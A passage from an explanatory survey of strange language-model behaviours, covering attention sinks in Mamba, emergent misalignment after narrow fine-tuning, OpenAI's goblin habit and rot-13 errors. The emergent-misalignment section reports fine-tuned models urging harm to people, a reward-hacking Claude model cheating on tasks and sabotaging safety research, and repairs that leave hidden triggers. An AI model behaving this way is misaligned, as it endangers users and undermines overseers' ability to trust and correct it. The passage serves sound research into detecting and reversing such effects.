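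Another approach keeps the sink and uses it to carry information. In *BOS Summary* (2026), Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues removed the causal mask for the start marker at a single layer, so that it could attend to the whole prompt. Later tokens, which attend to the marker anyway, could then get a summary of the prompt from it. Average accuracy on four image-and-text benchmarks rose by 1.2 to 1.7 points over ordinary step-by-step prompting. The sink also became weaker, as one would expect if its usefulness depends on carrying no information about the text.

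### A similar effect without softmax

Mamba models offer a harder test of the softmax account. They have no attention step and instead carry a state of fixed size from token to token, updating it as they read. *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (2024) showed that one can still rewrite each output as a weighted sum over earlier tokens. For one channel (one entry of the vectors), the weight that position $l$ gives to an earlier position $j$ is

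$$A_{lj} = (x_l^\top S\, x_j)\; \Delta(x_j)\; \exp\Bigl(-a \sum_{k=j+1}^{l} \Delta(x_k)\Bigr)$$

where $x_l$ and $x_j$ are the tokens' vectors, $S$ is a learned matrix, $a$ is a positive constant and $\Delta$ is a positive step size that depends on the token. These weights can be negative and don't have to sum to one, so a Mamba model has no spare attention to dispose of. The exponential also shrinks the weight of older tokens, which should count against the first one.

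*First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (Nguyen, Nguyen-Nhat and colleagues, 2026) found that the weights in Falcon-Mamba-7B concentrate on the first token, weakly in early layers and overwhelmingly in the last ones. The paper also proved, for a simplified model, that as depth increases, the vectors of nearly all sequences turn toward the first token's direction or its exact opposite. The first token has this role because it is the only one that no other token can influence. The same argument extends to Transformers with a causal mask.

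The theorem doesn't fully explain the measurement, though, because it describes where the vectors end up, not how large the weights are. If every vector in the formula were identical, only the exponential would distinguish the positions, and the most recent tokens would get the largest weights. The proof also treats depth as continuous and assumes all channels share the same step size and decay.

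Nguyen and colleagues had to adapt a score designed for softmax weights, so their figures aren't directly comparable with those for Transformers. They call theirs the first observation of a sink in this type of model, but *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026) had examined a "state sink" in Mamba-2 some months earlier and found that more than one set of components could account for it. Ran-Milo and colleagues, however, cite an earlier Mamba study among those that found little or no sink.

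If the Mamba result holds up, softmax can't be the only cause of attention sinks. It would still be the main cause in Transformers, where using sigmoid attention or adding gates that can close removes most or all of the effect, even with the causal mask in place. To find the cause in Mamba, researchers could change one part of the model, such as the decay or the step size, retrain it, and see whether the concentration on the first token goes away.

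## Emergent misalignment after narrow fine-tuning

Emergent misalignment occurs when a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. Users can see its effects, which is rarely true of attention sinks.

### How the effect came to light

Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues at the nonprofit Truthful AI found the effect by accident while testing how well models can describe themselves. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) reports that the team fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole, without mentioning the flaw. When the team asked the model to rate the security of its own code from 1 to 100, it gave a 15. It then rated its own alignment, meaning how well its values match human ones, at 40.

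Anna Sztyber-Betley, a computer scientist, suggested asking the model for a napalm recipe, which it refused to give. But harmless questions brought out strange answers. When a user complained about a husband, the model suggested baking him muffins with antifreeze in them. When asked for a wish, it wished it could kill humans who were dangerous to it.

The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave clearly misaligned answers 20% of the time on a set of eight questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set of 48. GPT-4o without this training almost never did. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the original team picked the eight questions afterwards for their interesting answers but fixed the larger set in advance. The lower figure is therefore the fairer estimate, although most later studies have used the eight questions.

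Nobody seems to have predicted the effect. In *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, a 2026 interview by 80,000 Hours, Evans recalls a small survey that asked people to guess the experiment's result, which they did not expect.

### What the controls rule out

Betley and colleagues trained other copies of GPT-4o on variations of the data. When they removed the security holes from the code, the misalignment disappeared, so training on code was not the cause. In another control, they kept the insecure code but had the user ask for it as an example for a computer security class. This also removed most of the misalignment. The code in this version was about as insecure as before, but the assistant was no longer deceiving the user.

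The team also compared the insecure-code model with jailbroken models, which were fine-tuned not to refuse harmful requests. The jailbroken models gave malicious answers to innocent questions much less often. This difference, together with the insecure-code model's refusal to give a napalm recipe, suggests that the model had not simply lost its safety training.

Training on numbers with bad associations, such as 666, also made models misaligned. Researchers at Imperial College London trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports, and got misaligned answers 40% of the time. Anthropic tested a more realistic case by training a Claude model on programming tasks, some of which it could pass by cheating. The model learned to cheat and also became misaligned in unrelated ways. According to Evans, it tried to sabotage safety research when Anthropic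 used it on a real codebase.

### A persona learned in pretraining

The leading explanation is that fine-tuning strengthens a persona the model already learned in pretraining. To predict text by many kinds of people, a model has to infer from a few lines what sort of person is writing. Later training gets it to write as one character, the helpful assistant. If new examples show the assistant slipping security holes into a beginner's program, fine-tuning can make those examples more probable by making that character more malicious. The more malicious character also behaves badly in conversations unrelated to code.

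A calculation with invented numbers shows why narrow data need not lead to a narrow change. Suppose there are three possible assistants, and that a helpful one writes insecure code in 5% of its answers and either kind of malicious one in 50%. Bayes' rule updates the probability of each character:

$$P(\text{character} \mid \text{data}) \propto P(\text{data} \mid \text{character})\; P(\text{character})$$

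| Assistant | At the start | After three insecure answers |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 98.9% | 8% |
| Malicious in general | 1.0% | 83% |
| Malicious only about code | 0.1% | 8% |

Both malicious assistants predict the data equally well, so the data can't change the ten-to-one odds between them. Evans makes the same argument without numbers, noting that pretraining text contains many people who are bad in general and hardly any who are kind and honest except when they write Python. The classroom control also fits this explanation, because a helpful assistant would give insecure code to a student who asked for it, so the probabilities would not change.

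Gradient descent does not literally apply Bayes' rule, and the actual model ends up with more than one persona. Evans describes it as a mixture in which most answers still come from the old helpful persona.

Another experiment from Evans's group supports the idea that models infer a whole character. The team fine-tuned a model on 90 harmless facts about Adolf Hitler's life and tastes, such as his liking for Wagner, none of which identifies him by itself. The model then gave its name as Hitler and expressed his political views, although the training data contained no politics.

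### Sparse autoencoders and the "toxic persona"

To look for such a persona inside a model, researchers need a way to read its activations. The individual numbers in an activation vector rarely have a clear meaning, because each one plays a part in many concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a separate small network that learns to rebuild each activation vector $h$ from a few items on a very long list of directions:

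$$h \approx b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Here $b$ is a constant vector, $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $f_i$ measures how strongly that feature is present. Training makes the sum as close to $h$ as possible while keeping almost every $f_i$ at zero. One such network for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has about 131,000 features and uses 64 of them at a time. Researchers interpret a feature by reading the texts that activate it most, and can use its direction as a steering vector.

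Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, applied this method to GPT-4o at OpenAI. Training on wrong answers in any of eight fields, from health to car maintenance, produced misalignment, while training on correct answers in the same fields did not. Subtle errors had a slightly stronger effect than cartoonish ones. The effect also appeared in a model that had never had safety training, and in reasoning models after reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers. The phrase "bad boy persona" appeared in some of these reasoning models' written reasoning.

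The team then searched for the cause among 2.1 million features:

1. They ran GPT-4o on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning on bad data and measured how much each feature's average activation had changed.
2. They took the 1,000 features that had increased the most.
3. They steered the model with each of these and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment.

The strongest of the ten features is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters and on jailbreak prompts that tell a model to play a role. The team named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o made it give malicious answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed such answers. The change in this feature separated every misaligned model in the comparison from every aligned one. Several of the other nine respond to sarcasm, including one for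 sarcastic bad advice.

The feature also gave early warning of misalignment. Its activation rose noticeably when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the misalignment score stayed at zero until bad examples made up 25% of the data for health advice and 75% for code. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. That model scored zero on the main misalignment test but had become more deceptive in other tests.

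The misalignment was surprisingly easy to reverse. After training GPT-4o on insecure code, the team fine-tuned it on 120 examples of secure code, which reduced misaligned answers to 0.1%. Using the same amount of correct health advice instead reduced them to 0.5%, even though the advice was unrelated to code.

### Cause or description

Steering with the toxic persona feature shows that the feature can cause misalignment, but not that fine-tuning causes misalignment through it. Steering with a direction that represents villains would probably make any model talk like a villain. Wang and colleagues also chose the feature partly because it had become more active in models that were already misaligned, so it may only reflect the misalignment. Two studies from 2026 tested more directly whether fine-tuning works through the feature.

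Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the search in four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They selected 126 features whose descriptions seemed relevant, and 25 of these produced misalignment when used to steer the models. The strongest, a "harmful jailbreak persona" in Gemma 3, made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice. Steering with random features that had also shifted during fine-tuning had almost no effect.

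However, subtracting the features that were best at producing misalignment did not always remove it. In Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, subtracting the strongest feature failed to repair the fine-tuned models in all three subject areas. Fine-tuning must therefore have caused misalignment in those models at least partly through something other than that feature.

To investigate where the features come from, Vetter and colleagues also ranked a million web documents by how strongly each one activated a feature. They found many stories about villains, domination and manipulation, often on blogs and fan sites. The developers of the four models have not published their training text, so the documents came from another model's public corpus and indicate only what kind of text could have produced the features.

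Further training on such documents mostly didn't bring the persona back, though it might have been expected to if they had created it. When the team turned the human-written documents into answers to made-up user requests and fine-tuned on them, the highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, in a run where 32% of answers were incoherent. When a model wrote new requests and answers based on the same documents, misalignment reached about 10% with few incoherent answers. Synthetic examples based on random documents had a weaker effect, about 4% instead of 10% in Gemma 3, so the content mattered as well as the format. One interpretation is that fine-tuning attaches an existing persona to the assistant rather than creating one, and that this requires examples that look like an assistant's answers.

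Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, avoided describing the persona after the fact by identifying it before any misaligned model existed. Nadaf gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct the same answer twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious. Because the answer was identical, the difference in activations could only reflect the description of the speaker. Nadaf repeated this in four subject areas, including code, and kept the four main directions of difference in each. On a scale from 0 to 1, the four sets of directions overlapped by 0.51 on average, compared with 0.0008 for random ones.

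Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while removing the shared directions from its activations. If the columns of $U$ are unit vectors at right angles that span these directions, the operation is

$$h' = h - U U^\top h$$

which leaves the rest of $h$ unchanged. A separate test added the persona directions to the original model.

| Model | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on bad advice | 27.7% |
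| Fine-tuned with the persona directions removed throughout | 0.0% |
| Fine-tuned with random directions removed throughout | 27.5% |
| Not fine-tuned, persona directions added at five increasing strengths | 0.0%, 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8%, 45.4% |
| Not fine-tuned, random direction added | 0% |

Nadaf fixed these directions before fine-tuning, so they can't just be a summary of what it did. But removing them during training also stopped the model from giving bad advice in the subject it was trained on, which it otherwise did about 90% of the time. The removal may have prevented the model from playing any bad character, or from learning to give the bad advice. Removing the directions only after training, while the model was answering, eliminated just 36% of the misalignment, so either the finished model has other ways to express it or the late removal was too weak. Nadaf also extracted the directions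 from an instruction-tuned model, so they could come from post-training instead of pretraining.

### Why training doesn't stop at bad code

A model could fit the data by learning only to write insecure code. In the April talk *Emergent Misalignment*, Evans (2025) suggested that the model changes more broadly because the training rewards malicious behavior in one area without any pressure to stay aligned elsewhere. This explains why the broad change is possible, but not why training produces it instead of the narrow one. A further explanation is that the broad change is easier to reach. Steering vectors raised the same question, since training found a general concept although a narrower rule would have fitted the examples.

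A toy model shows how "easier" can have a precise meaning. Let $u$ be a change to the assistant's general character and $v$ a change that affects only code. Suppose that a unit of $u$ does twice as much to make insecure code likely, and that training has to bring the total effect to 1:

$$2u + v = 1$$

Setting $u = 0$ and $v = 1$ would satisfy this with no side effects. But gradient descent starts from zero and moves each parameter in proportion to its influence, so it ends at $u = 0.4$ and $v = 0.2$. The general change then supplies 0.8 of the total effect and the narrow one 0.2. The training data does not penalize the effect of $u$ on other answers.

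The two accounts fit together. The persona account suggests that $u$ has so much influence in the toy model because pretraining has already built a representation of character that affects almost everything the model writes. Nadaf makes this connection, crediting Soligo and colleagues (2026) with the idea that the broad solution is easy to reach and explaining this by the persona directions. Evans also combines the accounts, arguing that a generally bad assistant is easier to match to the data than a selectively bad one.

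OpenAI's reinforcement learning results support this. In supervised fine-tuning, the model copies thousands of words written by another model instructed to be wrong, and it might pick up a bad character from them. A reward is just a number and contains far less information, yet training on rewards also produced broad misalignment. Wang and colleagues concluded that such misalignment must be "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it.

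*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that changing the learning schedule did not produce a solution that fitted the bad data equally well with clearly less misalignment. In most cases, misalignment increased as the training loss fell. This agrees with the ease account, but all the runs may have ended at the same solution, in which case the experiments explored few alternatives.

Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models throughout training and found that, on average, the models had learned 93% of the insecure-coding skill before any misalignment appeared. This timing is harder to explain, because if a change of character were the easiest way to learn the task, the skill and the misalignment should appear together. The change may have started too small for the test to detect, since the test required a statistically significant difference from a model trained on secure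 code.

Nadaf's measurements give this answer some support. The first training step on insecure code raised the probability of misaligned answers slightly more than a first step on the same code requested for a class. But a first step on ordinary, harmless chat raised it more than either, so most of the early increase has nothing to do with bad intent.

Blocking the persona features also has mixed results. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) reports that penalizing selected features prevents misalignment during one pass through the data, but that the misalignment returns when training continues. This could mean that training can easily produce the same behavior in several ways. Nadaf's stricter method, which removes the directions completely, still prevented misalignment after a second pass.

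### Repairs that leave a trigger behind

Briefly fine-tuning a misaligned model on good data may repair it less completely than it first appeared. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested three common remedies: mixing good data into the bad data, fine-tuning on good data afterwards, and inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behavior acceptable. After each, models could pass the standard tests and still become misaligned when the prompt resembled the original bad data.

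In one of these experiments, the researchers mixed ordinary recipes with a few seafood recipes that contained a poisonous ingredient. The resulting model gave sensible advice about making money quickly, but when asked how to do so in the maritime industry, it suggested stealing cargo from ships. A tester who didn't know about the seafood recipes would probably never ask about the maritime industry.

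Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a model on bad financial advice, then good, then bad again. Just 40 good examples seemed to repair the model, and it then resisted the second round of bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and once the team matched their lengths, the second round made the model misaligned again. Rao and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment and its repair both depend heavily on superficial properties of the data. Nadaf replies that the length mismatch was in the good answers Rao's team had generated, not in the datasets of earlier studies. The result therefore doesn't directly undermine the OpenAI repair, but it does show that researchers have to control for length.

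### Scores that depend on the judge and the model

Most studies measure misalignment by having a second model rate each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, rescored the same answers with different judges and slightly different rules for scores on the boundary, and the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%.

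They also fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on odd but harmless data, such as unpopular tastes in art, and got rates similar to the original 5.9%. These results come from different questions and judges, so only large differences between them mean much:

| Experiment | Training data | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Betley and colleagues, GPT-4o, larger set | Insecure code | 5.9% |
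| Nadaf, Qwen2.5 14B | Insecure code | 1.8–5.2% |
| Nadaf, Qwen2.5 14B | Insecure code for a class | 4.5–8.0% |
| Gupta and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | Unpopular tastes | 5.9% |
| Gupta and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | Toilet humor | 4.5% |
| Vetter and colleagues, Gemma 3 27B | Bad medical advice | 35.0% |

The third row fits poorly with the persona account. In Qwen, the classroom request did not reduce misalignment at all, although this control was the best evidence from GPT-4o that the apparent intent matters. Evans suggests that a weaker model may not understand well enough why hidden security holes are wrong. At rates this low, the effects of any unusual fine-tuning could also hide the difference. The rate for bad medical advice is too high for unusual fine-tuning alone to explain, and the same model trained on good medical advice gave no misaligned answers.

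Model size seems to affect whether fine-tuning on insecure code causes misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on bad advice misaligns much smaller models too.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, compared eight open models on 13 datasets and found no clear relationship with size. They replaced the single score with separate measurements of eight behaviors, including deception, discrimination and flattery. For each behavior, they calculated how much of the possible increase had occurred:

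$$\Delta = \frac{r_{\text{after}} - r_{\text{before}}}{1 - r_{\text{before}}}$$

where $r$ is the share of answers that show the behavior. A rise in deception from 60% to 76%, for example, gives 0.4. The average over all behaviors and datasets ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral 3 14B, which had also lost some of its general ability.

The older eight-question score tracked the overall size of the change fairly well but often did not show which behaviors had changed. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores, 68% differed by more than 0.2 on at least one behavior. After training on insecure code, the average score on the eight questions was zero, yet discrimination had risen by 0.18. These results fit OpenAI's finding that different features produce different kinds of bad behavior, and they are evidence against the idea that training turns a single "evil"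 setting up or down.

Domingues and colleagues also note that the competing explanations rest on different models, data and training methods, so nobody can yet compare them fairly. The near-zero result for Qwen3.8-27B is hard to interpret because the model may be unusually resistant to bad data, or this kind of fine-tuning may barely affect it. Only 16 of its 64 layers use full attention, and in the other 48 the team's adapters did not change the mechanism that moves information between tokens.

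## The goblin habit of the GPT-5 models

From late 2025, ChatGPT increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures as metaphors in answers about ordinary subjects. In *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?* (March 2026), the user pants2 complained of three goblins in four messages, including "this stuff turns into legal goblins fast". As in emergent misalignment, training in one narrow setting seems to have changed a model's answers elsewhere. Here, though, the developer investigated its own commercial models, using training records that nobody outside the company has seen.

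### The Nerdy personality

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) dates the first clear signs to November 2025. After the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include both words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" had risen 52%. OpenAI didn't find this especially alarming at the time.

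Use of the words rose much further with GPT-5.4 in March 2026. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, which added style instructions to the prompt. The Nerdy personality told the model to be a playful, "unapologetically nerdy" mentor and to undercut pretension with playful language. A second analysis found that Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI reasoned that a trend picked up from the internet would have spread more evenly.

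Northeastern Global News' *ChatGPT has a goblin problem* (2026) and PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'* give figures from OpenAI's chart of how mentions changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4:

| Personality | Change in "goblin" mentions |
|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881.4% |
| Quirky | +737.3% |
| Cynical | +452.9% |
| Friendly | +265% |
| Default | +64% |
| Professional, Efficient | Little change or a slight fall |

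The Nerdy instructions explain why that personality mentioned goblins more than the others did, but not why the mentions kept increasing from one model to the next. OpenAI therefore suspected that the increase came from training its models to follow personality instructions.

### Comparing answers to the same task

OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers that its models had written to the same task during reinforcement learning, some containing "goblin" or "gremlin" and others containing neither. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style stood out because it tended to score the answers with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI examined.

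The quantity that matters here is the average difference in reward $R$ between the two groups of answers:

$$\Delta = E[R \mid \text{creature word}] - E[R \mid \text{no creature word}]$$

In a simple model of reinforcement learning, each round multiplies the probability of every answer by $e^{\eta R}$, where $R$ is the answer's reward and $\eta$ is a small step size, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. The odds that an answer contains a creature word then change by a factor of about $e^{\eta\Delta}$ per round, so even a small reward advantage $\Delta$ compounds quickly. If the factor is 1.2, the odds are 38 times as high after 20 rounds, which is close to the 40-fold rise in the Nerdy personality. The factor and the number of rounds are only illustrative, because the 76.2% figure measures how often $\Delta$ was positive, and OpenAI doesn't say how large it was.

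Comparing answers to the same task rules out the possibility that goblins merely turned up in tasks where scores were high anyway. But an answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways too, and that playfulness may have raised the reward. OpenAI could check this by replacing "goblin" with a neutral word such as "problem" in finished answers and scoring them again, but it doesn't report such a test. The habit would grow whether the word or the playfulness raised the reward, because $\Delta$ is positive in both cases.

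### How the habit spread

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy instructions were in the prompt. To find out whether the habit had spread further, it tracked creature words during training with and without those instructions, and their frequency rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. Most creature words can still be concentrated in answers given with the instructions. For example, mentions might rise from 0.5% to 5% of answers with the instructions and from 0.01% to 0.1% without them.

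This is reasonable evidence of transfer, but it has no control. Something else in the same training run could have favored creature words in both conditions. A second run without the Nerdy reward would show whether those words still increased.

The live-traffic chart also fits poorly with equal growth, since mentions rose 40-fold in Nerdy but only 1.6-fold in Default. Ordinary talk of goblins in games and stories could hide part of the rise in Default, but the habit could have grown 40-fold there only if it accounted for less than 2% of Default's goblin mentions under GPT-5.2. The two comparisons may also cover different periods of training. The chart does suggest that the habit spread mainly to styles similar to Nerdy's, since the playful personalities gained the most and the businesslike ones hardly changed.

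OpenAI also describes a feedback loop. The reward favors a playful style, and some high-scoring answers contain goblins, so the model mentions goblins more often. Developers then reuse some of the model's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which makes the model even more likely to use the word. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as part of the same habit, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

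Training a model on a sample of answers should not by itself make a habit more common, because the model will roughly reproduce the rate in that sample. The habit would grow only if it were also selected for, either because developers keep the highest-scoring answers or because a reward acts on the new model as well. Copying could still carry the habit from one setting to another if answers written under the Nerdy instructions were later used as training examples without those instructions. OpenAI doesn't say whether this happened.

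It also doesn't say how many examples there were, though a few might be enough. Murray and colleagues found that only 220 of the roughly 940,000 prompts in Tülu 3's fine-tuning data teach the model who made it. Yet Tülu 3 sometimes attributes other companies' models to its own developer, Ai2.

### The remedies and GPT-5.5

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March. It also removed the reward signal that favored goblins and filtered examples with creature words out of its training data. Goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped after OpenAI retired Nerdy, but the drop is weak evidence about the effect of the training changes. Nerdy had produced two thirds of all mentions, so moving its users to other personalities would have cut the total by about two thirds even if the model had not changed.

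GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It never had the Nerdy personality option, yet it used the creature words more than GPT-5.4 did. This is the best evidence that the habit no longer depended on the Nerdy instructions. It is unclear whether the reused answers were responsible, because OpenAI doesn't say whether the faulty reward was still part of GPT-5.5's training.

OpenAI's staff noticed the problem as soon as they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that when Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, asked the model to draw a unicorn in text characters, the result looked more like a goblin. OpenAI then instructed Codex never to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". According to a news report excerpted on Slashdot, this ban appears twice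 in the 3,500-word instructions for GPT-5.5 but not in those for earlier models. The ban suppresses the words without changing the model, and OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without it.

The changes to the reward and the data could only affect later models, and OpenAI's account stops at GPT-5.5. Even if a later model lacked the goblin habit, that would be weak evidence for the proposed cause, because OpenAI changed the reward and the data together, and deleting creature words from the training examples would probably make the model use those words less often whatever had caused the habit.

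### What outsiders could test

Outsiders can't examine the reward scores, the answers written during training or the fine-tuning data, but they can test the finished models, and some did so in the days before OpenAI published its explanation. Arena, a site where people compare models, had been running GPT-5.5 without the ban. It posted a plot of creature words in successive GPT models and said the plot confirmed the trend.

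*Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, which reproduces Arena's statement, describes a small test that was less successful at eliciting the habit. Asked for a favorite word starting with "g" and ending with "n", GPT-5.2 chose "goblin" in 8 of 10 tries, GPT-5.4 in 3 and GPT-5.5 in none. When five models were asked what they would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure, only 2 of 50 replies mentioned goblins. The post treats these results as evidence against the habit being a side effect of reinforcement learning from human feedback, because such a side effect should have appeared in answers to simple questions. It leans toward the explanation that the habit is a state that coding personas sometimes bring out.

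Ten replies without a goblin are too few to support that conclusion, because they are compatible with a true rate as high as 26%. A question about favorite words is also a poor test for a habit of using goblins as metaphors. Tone seems to matter a great deal. One commenter asked GPT-5.5 for a wry sense of humor and got goblins in every other turn. By contrast, *The Gremlins and Goblins in ChatGPT* (Ace Linguist, 2026) describes always addressing Codex in an authoritative voice and never seeing a goblin there.

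### Where the first goblins came from

OpenAI explains how a reward made goblins more common in its models' answers, but not why answers with goblins scored higher. It doesn't say whether the scores came from human raters, a model trained to predict what raters like, or a language model told to judge how nerdy an answer was. Before OpenAI published its post, the blogger Scott Alexander guessed that a couple of raters had loved goblin imagery and that training had exaggerated their taste. OpenAI's findings support the idea that training exaggerated a preference, but don't show whether that preference came from raters. If the judge was a language model, it may have learned from ordinary text that nerds joke about gremlins in machines, or it may have been an earlier OpenAI model that already had the habit.

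The reward can't have produced the first goblins, because reinforcement learning only strengthens what a model already writes occasionally. Ace Linguist searched old chats and found "gremlin" in an answer from GPT-4o on November 23, 2024, a year before GPT-5.1. "Goblin" first appeared on March 27, 2025, in a chat that probably also used GPT-4o, and "gremlin" was frequent that spring. OpenAI accepts that the habit may have started before November 2025.

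Ace Linguist suspects that the models picked up the words from Tumblr, a blogging site whose users have long called themselves goblins and gremlins. Tumblr's owner reportedly agreed in 2024 to let OpenAI train on its data, and Reddit, where the usage is also common, made a similar deal that year. The timing is suggestive, but Ace Linguist could not establish whether either collection arrived in time to affect the models in question. One person's chat history can show only that the words were in use by a certain date, not how common they were. The dates in that history are compatible with OpenAI's account if earlier training made creature metaphors part of the model's casual style and the Nerdy reward then made them more frequent.

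### Whether such tics are inevitable

David Oks (2026), in *Language models are weird for the same reason human cultures are weird*, argues that the goblin habit is a normal by-product of how capable systems learn. Oks borrows an example from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. People in ancient Mesoamerica who lived on maize could develop pellagra, a fatal disease, unless they soaked the grain in water and ash. The disease took so long to appear that nobody could tell which part of the preparation prevented it, so it made sense to copy all of it, including useless customs such as blowing on the maize before cooking.

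Oks compares pretraining to biological evolution, because it corrects the model token by token, trillions of times. Post-training is compared to culture, because it gives far fewer corrections and scores whole answers. When the score doesn't show which feature of an answer earned the reward, the model does best to reproduce them all, so it learns to mention goblins or use the word "delve" along with useful skills. Oks calls this overfitting and concludes that adaptive learning always produces strange tics.

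Oks gets two details of the goblin case wrong. The essay attributes the scores to human raters, whom OpenAI doesn't mention. It also says that including "goblin" raised the score in 76% of cases, but OpenAI's 76% is a share of datasets.

The argument also has a gap. Coarse feedback makes learning noisy, but noise doesn't consistently favor any particular word. If goblins had nothing to do with the score, they would appear in good and bad answers alike, $\Delta$ would average zero, and the gains and losses would roughly cancel over enough answers. Reinforcement learning compares large numbers of answers with and without a given word, whereas a farming community rarely tries leaving out one custom at a time. OpenAI found a consistent advantage for goblins. So either the reward favored the word itself, in which case the model learned the reward correctly and "overfitting" is the wrong term,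 or the reward favored a playful tone that goblins tended to accompany. Only the second explanation matches the maize story. Replacing the word and scoring the answers again would show which explanation is right.

Oks takes several other examples from Murray and colleagues, but their best evidence comes from supervised fine-tuning, which corrects the model token by token, as pretraining does. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in Tülu 3's data, 85% of them in one coding dataset, and the model tends to answer elaborate language with code. About 250 other examples taught Tülu 3 to reject false claims, such as the claim that James Watt invented the airplane, but the model also denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. When the team retrained it with fewer of these examples, or added examples of true inventions, it rejected fewer true facts. Unbalanced data can therefore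 cause such faults even when feedback is dense, and balancing the data can reduce them, so "inevitable" is too strong.

The claim that every model will have tics is nearly impossible to refute, because anyone who finds a model without them can assume that they haven't looked hard enough. No one could have used it in 2025 to predict goblins rather than, say, owls. The claim about coarse feedback is easier to test. Researchers could train two copies of a model on the same tasks, giving one a single score per answer and the other a score for every sentence. If Oks is right, the second should pick up fewer tics. But if the scorer simply gives higher marks for mentioning goblins, scoring each sentence would reward those mentions more precisely, and the habit should grow faster.

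## Answer probability, an effect predicted before it was observed

In every case so far, someone noticed an odd behavior and researchers explained it afterwards. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) made the prediction first. Because language models are trained mainly to predict the next word of internet text, the researchers expected a model to make more mistakes when the correct answer is an unlikely piece of text, even in tasks where a fixed rule determines the answer.

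They call this the teleological approach, after the Greek word for a goal, and compare it to reasoning in biology. Clark's nutcracker, a bird that stores thousands of seeds each year, needs a good spatial memory. It does better on memory tests than the scrub jay, a relative that depends much less on stored food.

### A cipher worked by hand

Their main example is the shift cipher called rot-13, which moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet. People on puzzle forums use it to hide hints. One test sentence was "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?", whose last word becomes "bjy" in code. To decode it, number the letters from 1 to 26, subtract 13, and add 26 if the result is below 1:

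| Coded letter | Number | Minus 13 | Final number | Decoded letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | 2 | −11 | 15 | o |
| j | 10 | −3 | 23 | w |
| y | 25 | 12 | 12 | l |

The answer is "owl". The word "own" would fit the sentence much better, but its code is "bja", so it can't be right. The calculation doesn't depend on what the words mean or how common they are. GPT-4 nevertheless answered "own".

Bayes' rule shows how this can happen. The model has to find the most probable output for a given input, and

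$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{input}) \propto P(\text{input} \mid \text{output})\; P(\text{output})$$

The first factor on the right measures how well the coded text fits a candidate answer. The second is the probability of that answer as a piece of text, regardless of the coded text. With rot-13, the first factor is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for every other, so the second should make no difference. But a neural network only estimates the first factor, and its estimates for wrong answers are rarely exactly zero.

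Suppose that "own" is 1,000 times as likely as "owl" at the end of this sentence, and that the model thinks there is a 1% chance that "own" would produce the code "bjy" and a 99% chance that "owl" would. The odds in favor of "own" are then 1,000 × 0.01 / 0.99, or about 10 to 1, and the model gets the word wrong. If it cuts its error from 1% to 0.01%, the odds become 10 to 1 in favor of "owl". When the correct word is "own", even the larger error is harmless, because both factors favor the right answer. (The numbers are invented, and McCoy and colleagues don't claim that a model calculates the two factors separately.)

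### Three predictions

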